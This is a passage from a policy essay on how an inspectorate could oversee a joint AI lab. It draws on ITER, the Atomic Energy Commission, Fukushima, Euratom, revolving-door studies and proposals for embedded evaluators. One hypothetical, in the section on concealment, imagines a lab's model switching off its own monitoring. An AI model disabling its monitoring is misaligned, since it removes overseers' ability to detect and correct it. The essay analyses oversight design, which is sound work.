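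The measurement also spread the technology. Once the British had confirmed the result, laboratories elsewhere turned to tokamaks, and Princeton soon converted its main machine into one. This was good for fusion, but if inspectors confirmed that a new AI training method works, every rival could learn where to spend its money. An information barrier, which lets inspectors check a fact without revealing the secrets around it, wouldn't prevent this, because the fact would be the valuable secret.

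### Which fusion research did states share?

States could share tokamak research because it had little to do with bombs. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union kept even this work secret at first but declassified most of it in 1958, after it became clear that controlled fusion would be difficult and that magnetic machines were poor weapons.

They were more careful with inertial fusion, in which lasers or other drivers crush a tiny pellet of fuel until it ignites. The physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb. The United States kept much of this research secret for decades, declassified a large part of it only in the 1990s, and still classifies some target designs and computer codes. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target. It was built largely to help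 maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions.

ITER pools only magnetic fusion research. Its generous licences and light rules on peaceful use would have been much riskier for inertial fusion, which is closer to weapons. States that pooled uranium enrichment, which is closer still, suffered a serious leak of technology.

The founders of a joint AI lab would find it hard to draw a similar line. They could separate some work, such as models trained on dangerous biological data. But the methods that make a model better at mathematics or programming may also make it better at cyberattacks, and researchers often can't tell in advance which abilities will improve. Sharing only what was clearly harmless might give members too little to justify the cost, while sharing general methods would leave the inspectorate with more capable projects to watch.

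### Could someone misuse a fusion plant?

A working fusion plant could help make a bomb, even though its fuel contains no uranium or plutonium. If someone put ordinary uranium around the chamber, neutrons from the fusion reaction would turn some of it into plutonium.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, about 2 × 10^25 atoms, as enough for a first bomb. Each fusion of deuterium and tritium releases one neutron and about 2.8 × 10^-12 joules of energy, so a plant with 2,500 megawatts of fusion power would release roughly 9 × 10^20 neutrons a second. Most would be lost or needed to make more tritium. If one neutron in twenty produced an atom of plutonium, a rough calculation suggests the plant would make 8 kilograms in about five days. With the same fraction, ITER, which will run at 500 megawatts for 400 seconds at a time, would need more than 5,000 full pulses.

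Glaser and Goldston (2012), in *Proliferation risks of magnetic fusion energy*, considered how a state might use a fusion plant to make material for nuclear weapons. A secret plant would be a poor choice, because its size, power use and heat would make it harder to hide than centrifuges. A state might instead slip uranium into a declared plant. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching this, because a pure fusion plant needs no uranium around its chamber, and they could look for the uranium's radiation.

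The fastest way to make plutonium for a weapon was to convert a declared fusion plant openly. Glaser and Goldston estimated that the conversion would take one to two months, and that the plant could then make enough plutonium for a weapon in about a week. Unlike a fission reactor, the plant would contain no plutonium at the start. Other governments would have time to respond, and could stop production by disabling the power supply or cooling equipment without causing a major release of radiation. Glaser and Goldston concluded that the risk could be much lower than with fission if designers made the plants easy to inspect.

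Whether fusion plants should come under IAEA safeguards is now a practical question. The agency's safeguards cover uranium, plutonium and thorium but not tritium, so a plant without these three materials could fall outside routine inspection. American regulators decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors, and Tennessee has since licensed a commercial fusion project (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy for Bull Run*, 2026). In December 2026 the European Commission proposed to have rules ready by 2034 for the EU's first commercial plants.

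The case against full safeguards is that inspectors would spend time accounting for nuclear material that fusion plants don't contain, and would burden an industry that has yet to sell any electricity. Some inspection could still be useful, on the argument that the risk comes from what a state could add later, such as uranium. Checking a plant's design and occasionally looking for uranium would be cheap if companies planned for it before construction. Tritium is a separate worry because a few grams can increase the power of a fission bomb.

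Even the simple rule of "no uranium" needs some care, because ITER plans to store tritium in beds of depleted uranium, an ordinary use. Inspectors would have to know how much uranium belonged in the beds and check that none had moved to the chamber. That is still much easier than working out what a chip has been used for.

The warning time would differ even more. A state that seized a fusion plant would need weeks to start producing plutonium in it, while someone who stole a frontier model's weights could be running the model the same day.

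### How far the comparison goes

Fusion was far from commercial use when states agreed to share it. Nuclear News dates ITER's launch to 1985, and the members signed the Agreement 21 years later. No company was close to profiting from fusion, so governments gave up little by promising one another free research licences. AI companies already sell frontier models, so a government that shared their methods would be giving away something valuable now. Fusion itself is becoming more commercial, and the members might find it harder to agree on the same terms today.

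ITER's slow pace also helped its regulator. ASN set the hold point more than seven years before ITER asked to pass it. Perrier noted that ITER was the first machine of its kind for the regulator as well as for the builders, but the regulator had years to study it. ASN could then refuse permission without fearing that a rival would finish first. Nearly five years later, the sections had still not been welded. A pause of that length would outlast several generations of AI models, and the lab's owners would press for an exception long before it ended.

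The harm from an accident at ITER would also fall mainly on people in or near France, so the French regulator has a strong reason to be strict. But a stolen or badly behaved AI model could do most of its damage in countries that had no part in regulating it.

A hold point should still work for a joint AI lab if the treaty set it before the lab had a model to defend. It would have to come before a step that inspectors could see and the lab couldn't reverse. Starting a training run is a weak candidate, because the lab can stop the run and delete the result. Letting the finished weights leave a secure building is a better one, because nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

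## Would the inspectorate favour the joint lab?

ITER's regulator could refuse permission partly because it had no stake in the project. Inspectors who shared a director or a budget with a joint AI lab would have a stake in the lab's success. They might be lenient with the lab, and might also stop its rivals' work on weak evidence to protect its lead.

Harsh treatment of a company is easier to notice than leniency towards the joint lab. A company loses money from the day inspectors stop its training run, and its lawyers will demand reasons. If inspectors favour the joint lab, nobody in particular has a grievance until something goes wrong, so the leniency could last for years. Inspectors might instead treat their own lab more strictly than others to prove their independence, but they could hardly keep that up if the lab's managers controlled their careers.

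### Where the bias would come from

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because a few firms that each gain a lot will lobby harder than millions of people who each lose a little. Firms often want rules that keep competitors out. Stigler studied American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers relied on them and where rail journeys were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

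If the owners of a joint lab also governed the inspectorate, they would choose its head and approve its spending, so they might not need to lobby it. But Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people can allege capture too easily. Inspectors who clear the lab may have found nothing wrong, so critics would need to show that they treated other labs differently on the same evidence.

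A shared budget would make inspectors lenient if halting the lab reduced everyone's funding, including their own. Shared leadership would affect promotions, because an ambitious inspector would know that the director's reputation depended on the next model. Shared prestige could make inspectors lenient even without pressure from above. CFG called the planned European lab the "world's best funded non-profit AI initiative", and people who work for an organisation with that reputation may not want to embarrass it.

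Measurement is also a problem. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who divides effort between several tasks, when the employer can measure the results of some tasks better than others. If the employer rewards measured results, the worker neglects the other tasks. Suppose an extra hour spent improving an AI model adds €30 to a manager's bonus, while an extra hour checking its safety adds €5, because nobody can see the accident that the check prevented. A manager who cares only about the bonus, and finds both tasks equally tiring, will spend every hour on improvements.

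The employer could cut the bonus for improvements, but that would weaken the lab. Holmström and Milgrom suggest instead putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. This is an argument for separating inspectors from developers even if everyone is honest.

Separating the inspectorate from the joint lab would not remove the problem, because inspectors can prove some violations by measurement but must use judgement for others. They can prove that a rival broke the limit on training computation by counting the computation it used. An exclusive joint lab would be exempt from that limit, so any case against it would rest on judgement. If governments rewarded inspectors for the number of violations they proved, even honest inspectors would spend most of their time on the lab's rivals.

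### When concealment pays

Suppose inspectors discover that the joint lab's newest model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. If they report this, the lab must stop work for six months. A director who cared only about the organisation's finances would hide the finding if:

loss from halting the lab > chance of exposure × penalty if exposed

The figures in this table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of euros.

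| Arrangement | Loss from halting the lab | Chance of exposure | Penalty | Expected penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation, shared budget | 100 | 20% | 300 | 60 | Conceal |
| The same, plus a second, independent inspector | 100 | 36% | 300 | 108 | Report |
| Separate budgets, set by one council | 40 | 20% | 150 | 30 | Conceal |
| Separate budgets and councils | 5 | 20% | 150 | 30 | Report |

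With a shared budget, concealing the fault saves €100 million and carries an expected loss of €60 million. The director would report the fault only if the chance of exposure were above one in three. An inspectorate with its own budget and council would lose only about €5 million from the halt, mostly in extra work, so it would report the fault. But separate accounts don't help much if the same delegates control both. In the third row, the delegates punish the inspectorate for the halt by cutting its budget by €40 million, and it learns not to report faults.

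The second row keeps the combined organisation unchanged but adds another inspector, who also has a 20% chance of exposing the fault. If the two chances are independent, the fault has a 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% chance of being exposed, and concealing it is no longer worthwhile.

*Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) gives a subtler reason for using more than one inspector. In its model, a firm has two secrets and can reward a regulator for keeping quiet. A single regulator who learns both secrets knows exactly how much silence is worth to the firm. Two regulators who each learn one secret don't know what the other has found, which makes it harder for either to strike a profitable deal, so the government can prevent collusion more cheaply. An AI treaty could similarly have one team check the lab's computing records and another test its models. The model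 doesn't directly address separating inspectors from a lab, though. The benefit of dividing the work also depends on the regulators being corruptible, since honest ones would do better to share what they know.

A similar calculation applies to harshness towards rivals. If stopping a competitor on weak grounds is worth €80 million to the joint lab, and a combined organisation has a 30% chance of having to pay a €200 million penalty for it, the expected penalty is €60 million and the abuse is profitable. If the victim can appeal to a court and raise that chance to 50%, the expected penalty becomes €100 million, which is more than the gain. A separate inspectorate would gain nothing from the abuse.

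Real directors also care about safety, and may care about their friends. They may expect any exposure to happen after they've left, which makes concealment more tempting than the table shows. Separation could make the inspectorate too ready to order a halt, since it would lose €5 million while the lab lost €100 million. The lab would therefore also need a right of appeal.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

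The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a closer parallel than the IAEA because it ran large laboratories. A 1954 law required it to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these duties proved incompatible in one agency. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

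In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type that makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

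The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report, and would show it to its congressional oversight committee only in confidence. Its own staff were more optimistic than the experts, because the companies had promised to run more tests. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies answer the safety questions before running the reactor. One of the majority, Harold Vance, admitted they would not ordinarily do this, but said waiting might delay a very important programme.

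Walker and Wellock explain the decision in terms close to Holmström and Milgrom's. A new reactor was a tangible sign of progress, while safety was largely a matter of judgement. Officials also found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. Walker and Wellock don't think the AEC was careless, and note that its early rules reflected the best science available. Congress was also pushing it to go faster. In 1956 two members of the oversight committee that objected to the secrecy proposed making the AEC build six pilot plants itself.

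The reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963, and some of its fuel melted in 1966 when a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt. The outside experts were right that engineers knew too little about this kind of reactor, though the accident doesn't show that the experts had foreseen the fault.

After the dispute, congressional staff considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people, which had also worried the consultants of 1946. Congress kept both functions in one agency but made concealment harder by making the expert committee permanent, having its reports on licence applications published, and requiring public hearings.

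They did not satisfy the AEC's critics for long. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two duties belonged in different agencies. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that divided the AEC. The following January, the NRC took over regulation, and a new research agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

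On its blog, the NRC (2014) credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight", though it is hardly a neutral judge. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which is not very surprising, since many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

The government's own weapons sites give better evidence that separation matters. The NRC did not regulate most of them, so the Department of Energy went on supervising the safety of plants it owned. In 1989 federal agents raided its Rocky Flats plutonium plant near Denver, and the company running the plant later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. By then several of the department's sites were badly contaminated. The comparison with commercial plants isn't entirely fair, because weapons work was older, dirtier and more secret, though a joint AI lab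 might be secretive too.

Some critics think the NRC has become too cautious without a promotional role. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A separate AI inspectorate might face the same complaint from governments that want their lab to move faster.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept its main nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power, until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. A parliamentary commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in 2012 that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity to the plant. Years earlier, when officials considered requiring protection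 against long power cuts, they asked the power companies to help explain why such protection was unnecessary.

In September 2012 Japan moved nuclear regulation to a new, legally independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and restricted the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority required existing reactors to meet stricter rules before they could restart. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the new rules.

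This looks like a real change in enforcement, but it had causes besides separation. Parliament strengthened the law at the same time, and after the accident any regulator would have been under pressure to look strict. Kurokawa's commission had warned that renaming institutions or replacing people would not be enough. In late 2022 it emerged that the authority's officials had met privately with the industry ministry about letting reactors run longer, before the authority's commissioners had discussed the matter in public.

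### Euratom's inspectors

From its foundation in 1957, Euratom was supposed to help build up a nuclear industry and also to check that companies used nuclear material only for the purposes they had declared. During the NPT negotiations, Euratom's members wanted to keep its inspectors instead of accepting the IAEA's. The Soviet Union objected that West Germany's allies would in effect be inspecting West Germany, and Japan did not want to accept stricter inspection than its European competitors.

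In 1973 the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons agreed on a compromise, which took effect in 1977. Euratom's inspectors continued their work, and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Japan negotiated similar treatment for its national system. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to share more equipment and work, because sending two sets of inspectors to do the same job was expensive.

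The Soviet worry had some basis. In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Italy with about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate and never delivered it. Most accounts say the uranium went to Israel. Euratom learned of the loss within months, but the public didn't hear about it until Paul Leventhal, a former US Senate aide, disclosed it in 1977. Euratom may have kept quiet partly out of embarrassment, though governments with diplomatic reasons for secrecy also knew. IAEA inspectors might have missed the theft too, since their strictest checks applied only to more refined material.

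There is no famous case since 1977 of the IAEA exposing something that Euratom had hidden. Euratom's inspectors may have been honest all along, or they may have been more careful because others would check their work. The main proven benefit of the IAEA's checks is that they gave outsiders more reason to believe Euratom's inspectors. That benefit would make outside checks worthwhile for a joint AI lab, since a rival state that distrusted the lab's inspectors might speed up its own programme even if the inspectors were right.

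### The European Commission's two roles

Euratom's inspectors now work for the European Commission, which has a similar double role in AI. It helped to start the new European lab, EFAI, and it alone enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. In 2024, the Commission set up a single AI Office to both supervise powerful models and encourage European AI.

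If EFAI released a powerful model, the Commission would have to decide whether its own lab had assessed the risks properly. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer of such a model. But the Act exempts models made and used purely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't cover research on a model before release. EFAI might therefore do dangerous work for some time before the Commission had to judge it under the Act.

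The penalties would also give the Commission much less power over EFAI, its own lab, than over rivals such as Google, even though the same formula applies to every provider. The maximum fine for a model's provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google, 3% would be billions of euros. A non-profit lab with little turnover would face at most €15 million, less than 1.5% of EFAI's initial funding.

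American companies could easily suspect the Commission of treating them harshly. If it fined one of them while EFAI was preparing a competing model, the company would probably call the fine protectionism, whatever the evidence. It could then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce the fine. Outsiders would find it much harder to challenge a decision not to act against EFAI. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about that model, but the Commission would decide how to respond.

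The AI Act already offers a partial remedy. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission could promise in advance to have outside experts evaluate every powerful EFAI model and to publish their conclusions. The promise would be more convincing if someone other than the Commission chose the experts.

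### A standards body that the labs would fund

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Leading labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. He expected industry to provide most of the body's funding, because testing needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

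The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asked whether a body funded by the labs could ever tell them to stop. FINRA's record gives some reason for doubt. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that a former head of enforcement there thought some large firms found it cheaper to pay its fines than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it, although SLCG advises lawyers who bring securities cases and so has an interest in finding misconduct.

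Hassabis answers the capture objection by pointing to the board. His essay says only that the board would include independent experts, but in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described one with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Such people would have reputations to protect and little need for the labs' money.

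The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because FINRA already has a similar safeguard. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, and that critics still worry about public governors whose interests change over time. They also compare the plan to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An independent board can overrule a timid director but can do little if a lab withdraws its money or models after a bad result.

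Nguyen and colleagues propose that funding from outside the industry cover the writing of safety standards, that labs pay for shared testing tools, and that public-interest institutions run the tests. Labs would also have to promise funding and access together for several years at a time. A lab that failed a test would therefore still have to pay, which would reduce the loss from halting it, the left-hand side of the concealment formula.

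The plan has since lost one of its safeguards, government oversight. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without it and hoped to launch their body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body would set standards for testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

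Smaller companies worry more about harshness. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). His complaint fits Stigler's argument, since a costly test that Google can easily afford might keep a newcomer out of the market. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups, but not one whose model was good enough to compete.

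Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a government agency with the power from the first day to block a release. Public funding would end the labs' financial influence over their inspectors, but the inspectors would still be biased if the same government also owned a lab, as the Department of Energy's record at its weapons sites suggests.

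If an industry body's inspectors ignored a serious fault at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, the other two would have a reason to complain because the three companies compete. They might still agree to keep standards low for everyone. An inspectorate tied to an exclusive joint lab would lack this protection, because the lab would have no rivals to complain.

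## What happens when staff move between the lab and the inspectorate?

An inspectorate with its own director, budget and council could still employ people who used to work at the joint lab or hope to work there next. This would be hard to avoid, because both bodies need people who have trained frontier models and seen them go wrong, and only a few labs do that work. If the joint lab were the only one allowed to do it, after some years everyone with recent experience would be its current or former employee.

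Government AI institutes already recruit from the labs. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Jade Leung, from OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's chief technology officer. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left government and joined Anthropic in 2025. These few prominent cases don't show that anyone's judgement suffered.

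Higher pay draws people towards the labs. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), which is generous for the civil service. Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco starting at around $300,000, not counting shares in the company.

### What people take with them

Someone who moves from the lab to the inspectorate brings knowledge that inspectors can't easily get elsewhere. She knows how a team might split one large training run into several smaller ones, and which reassuring test results mean little. Her former colleagues may explain a problem to her more openly than they would to a stranger, but she may also trust them too readily.

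A former inspector who joins the lab can help it find its own faults before inspectors do, but also knows which records inspectors sample, how much notice they give and what makes them suspicious. Iraq reportedly learned how to hide its nuclear weapons programme partly from Iraqis who had worked at the IAEA. In AI, a former inspector could do more damage by joining a hidden project than by joining the joint lab, which inspectors would know about.

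The hope of a later job at the lab can affect an inspector's work even if she never leaves the inspectorate. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that this influence, unlike a bribe, doesn't need an explicit agreement. If inspectors notice that the lab hires the agreeable ones, they can infer that being agreeable improves their chances, without any incriminating message for investigators to find.

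### Patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank supervisors

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office, where many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who approved about 67 of every 100 applications from other firms would approve between 76 and 79 from a future employer.

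Several findings count against an innocent explanation, such as good firms filing better applications and also attracting more examiners. The office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random, so examiners couldn't pick the easy ones. The effect persisted when Tabakovic and Wollmann allowed for how generous each examiner generally was and how successful each firm was. Later patents also cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

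Examiners were also lenient with firms that might have hired them. Grant rates were 6.2–11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as the examiner's eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left the office, but not those who stayed, also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. The paper measures toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they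 charged the company's chief executive personally.

The lawyers who went to private firms had won larger damages than their colleagues when a case involved damages, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had 28% higher damages in their cases, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These lawyers may have been more able, but deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and found no such toughness among lawyers who left for other firms.

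The study also found some signs of leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when their future firms employed many former SEC staff. The study couldn't cover people the SEC investigated and decided not to charge, because the SEC doesn't publish their names. This is a large gap, since not bringing a case would have been the safest way for a lawyer to please a future employer.

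In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was strict. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have moved to banks at such times. They think the pattern better fits a "schooling" explanation, in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. If so, the danger is that regulators will make rules unnecessarily complex, because their expertise is worth more when few others understand the rules.

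That study measures flows of staff, not individual decisions. Banks may need more former regulators when the rules are strict, and some of the regulators they hire may still have been lenient with them before they left. Lucca and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how examiners treated a future employer and other firms. deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. That comparison might miss someone who was tougher than her colleagues overall but lenient toward the one firm she wanted to join.

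The jobs also reward different behaviour. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants to hire someone who knows how to win such cases, and an SEC lawyer can demonstrate this with a large public victory. A patent examiner who rejects a weak application gets no publicity and annoys the firm that filed it, whose name and address appear on the paperwork. Supervisors are supposed to review junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their approval as mostly a rubber stamp. *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025), a survey of this research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also finds that the effects vary by agency.

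The prospect of a job at the joint AI lab could make an inspector stricter or more lenient, depending on the role. Finding a subtle fault in the lab's newest model would help her get a job on its safety team, but if the lab wanted someone to get models through inspection quickly, accepting its excuses would help her more. Much of her work would be hard for outsiders to see, like a patent examiner's, and a decision not to open an investigation would leave little trace.

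The comparison with securities lawyers is less reassuring if only one lab may do frontier work. A securities regulator's lawyer can impress many law firms, and if one company dislikes her toughness, a rival may want to hire her. An inspector who wants to return to frontier research could work only for the lab she inspects.

### How nuclear agencies manage their staff

The IAEA has always recruited from the industry it inspects. Its inspectors need scientific or engineering training and usually practical experience, so many come from national laboratories, regulators and nuclear companies. The agency normally limits professional staff to seven years, with some exceptions. The limit brings in people with recent knowledge and lets more countries supply staff. But an inspector who will need another job within seven years has a reason to stay on good terms with governments or companies that might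 hire them.

States can also refuse individual inspectors. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency gives the state each inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to object. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors. Iran barred 38 inspectors in 2007. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more. Rafael Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran.

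A government with an AI company to protect would probably demand the right to refuse individual inspectors, sometimes with good reason, since few companies would welcome an inspector who had left the joint lab a month earlier. But a state with something to hide could turn away the experts most likely to find it, and former employees of the joint lab would be the easiest to exclude. A treaty could let each state refuse a few inspectors without giving a reason and require evidence of a conflict of interest for any further refusals.

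The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at commercial nuclear plants. They work there every day and can go almost anywhere without notice, but remain NRC employees. The NRC generally moves them on after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. Because there are dozens of similar plants, a resident can use most of what she has learned at the next one.

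An inspector leaving an exclusive AI lab would have no equivalent site to move to. She could search for hidden projects, where her knowledge would be useful, but she would stop seeing the newest systems. Seven years at the lab would also be far too long, because AI goes through several generations of models in that time. An inspector might approve the design of one system and later have to judge whether that approval had been a mistake.

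Japan has a stricter rule about where people may go, banning Nuclear Regulation Authority staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. For the first five years the law allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases. The ban was meant to end a system in which officials inspected reactors for a few years and then returned to the industry ministry, where their next promotion depended on people who wanted the reactors running.

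The rule limits where staff can go when they leave the authority, but not where it can recruit them from. Most of its first employees came from the old regulator inside the industry ministry, since few other people in government knew how to do the work. In 2022 former ministry officials held the top three posts in the authority's secretariat. That doesn't mean they favoured the industry, and the authority later refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart. To get more technical staff, the authority absorbed a separate public body of nuclear safety experts in 2014. An AI inspectorate could do the same only if such a body already existed.

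### Evaluators who work inside the labs

AI companies have begun experimenting with something like the NRC's residents. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to their offices and systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that these evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He cites bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

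In November, Amodei proposed legally requiring frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, one of five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that every frontier company would have to give these evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would separately test the models.

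The technical case for resident evaluators is strong. Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have been using a dangerous model internally for months. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Apollo Research has an interest in the idea, since it evaluates models and has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the soundness of the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

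Resident evaluators at a joint lab can also learn how frontier research works without being employed by the lab. Over time, this would give the inspectorate its own experts and make it less dependent on hiring the lab's former staff.

Anthropic first brought in a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now work inside the company and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

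Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. Other financial ties are harder to avoid. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture, and each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

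Critics doubt that such evaluators can be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. A law of the kind Amodei proposes could prevent that, if the company couldn't choose more accommodating evaluators instead.

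Job offers can also compromise an evaluator's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. An evaluator could therefore be considering a much better-paid job at a company while judging its model. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes how people move between AI companies, charities that fund safety research and evaluation organisations. For example, the co-founder of one evaluation organisation had been an adviser at OpenAI and then worked for one of these charities.

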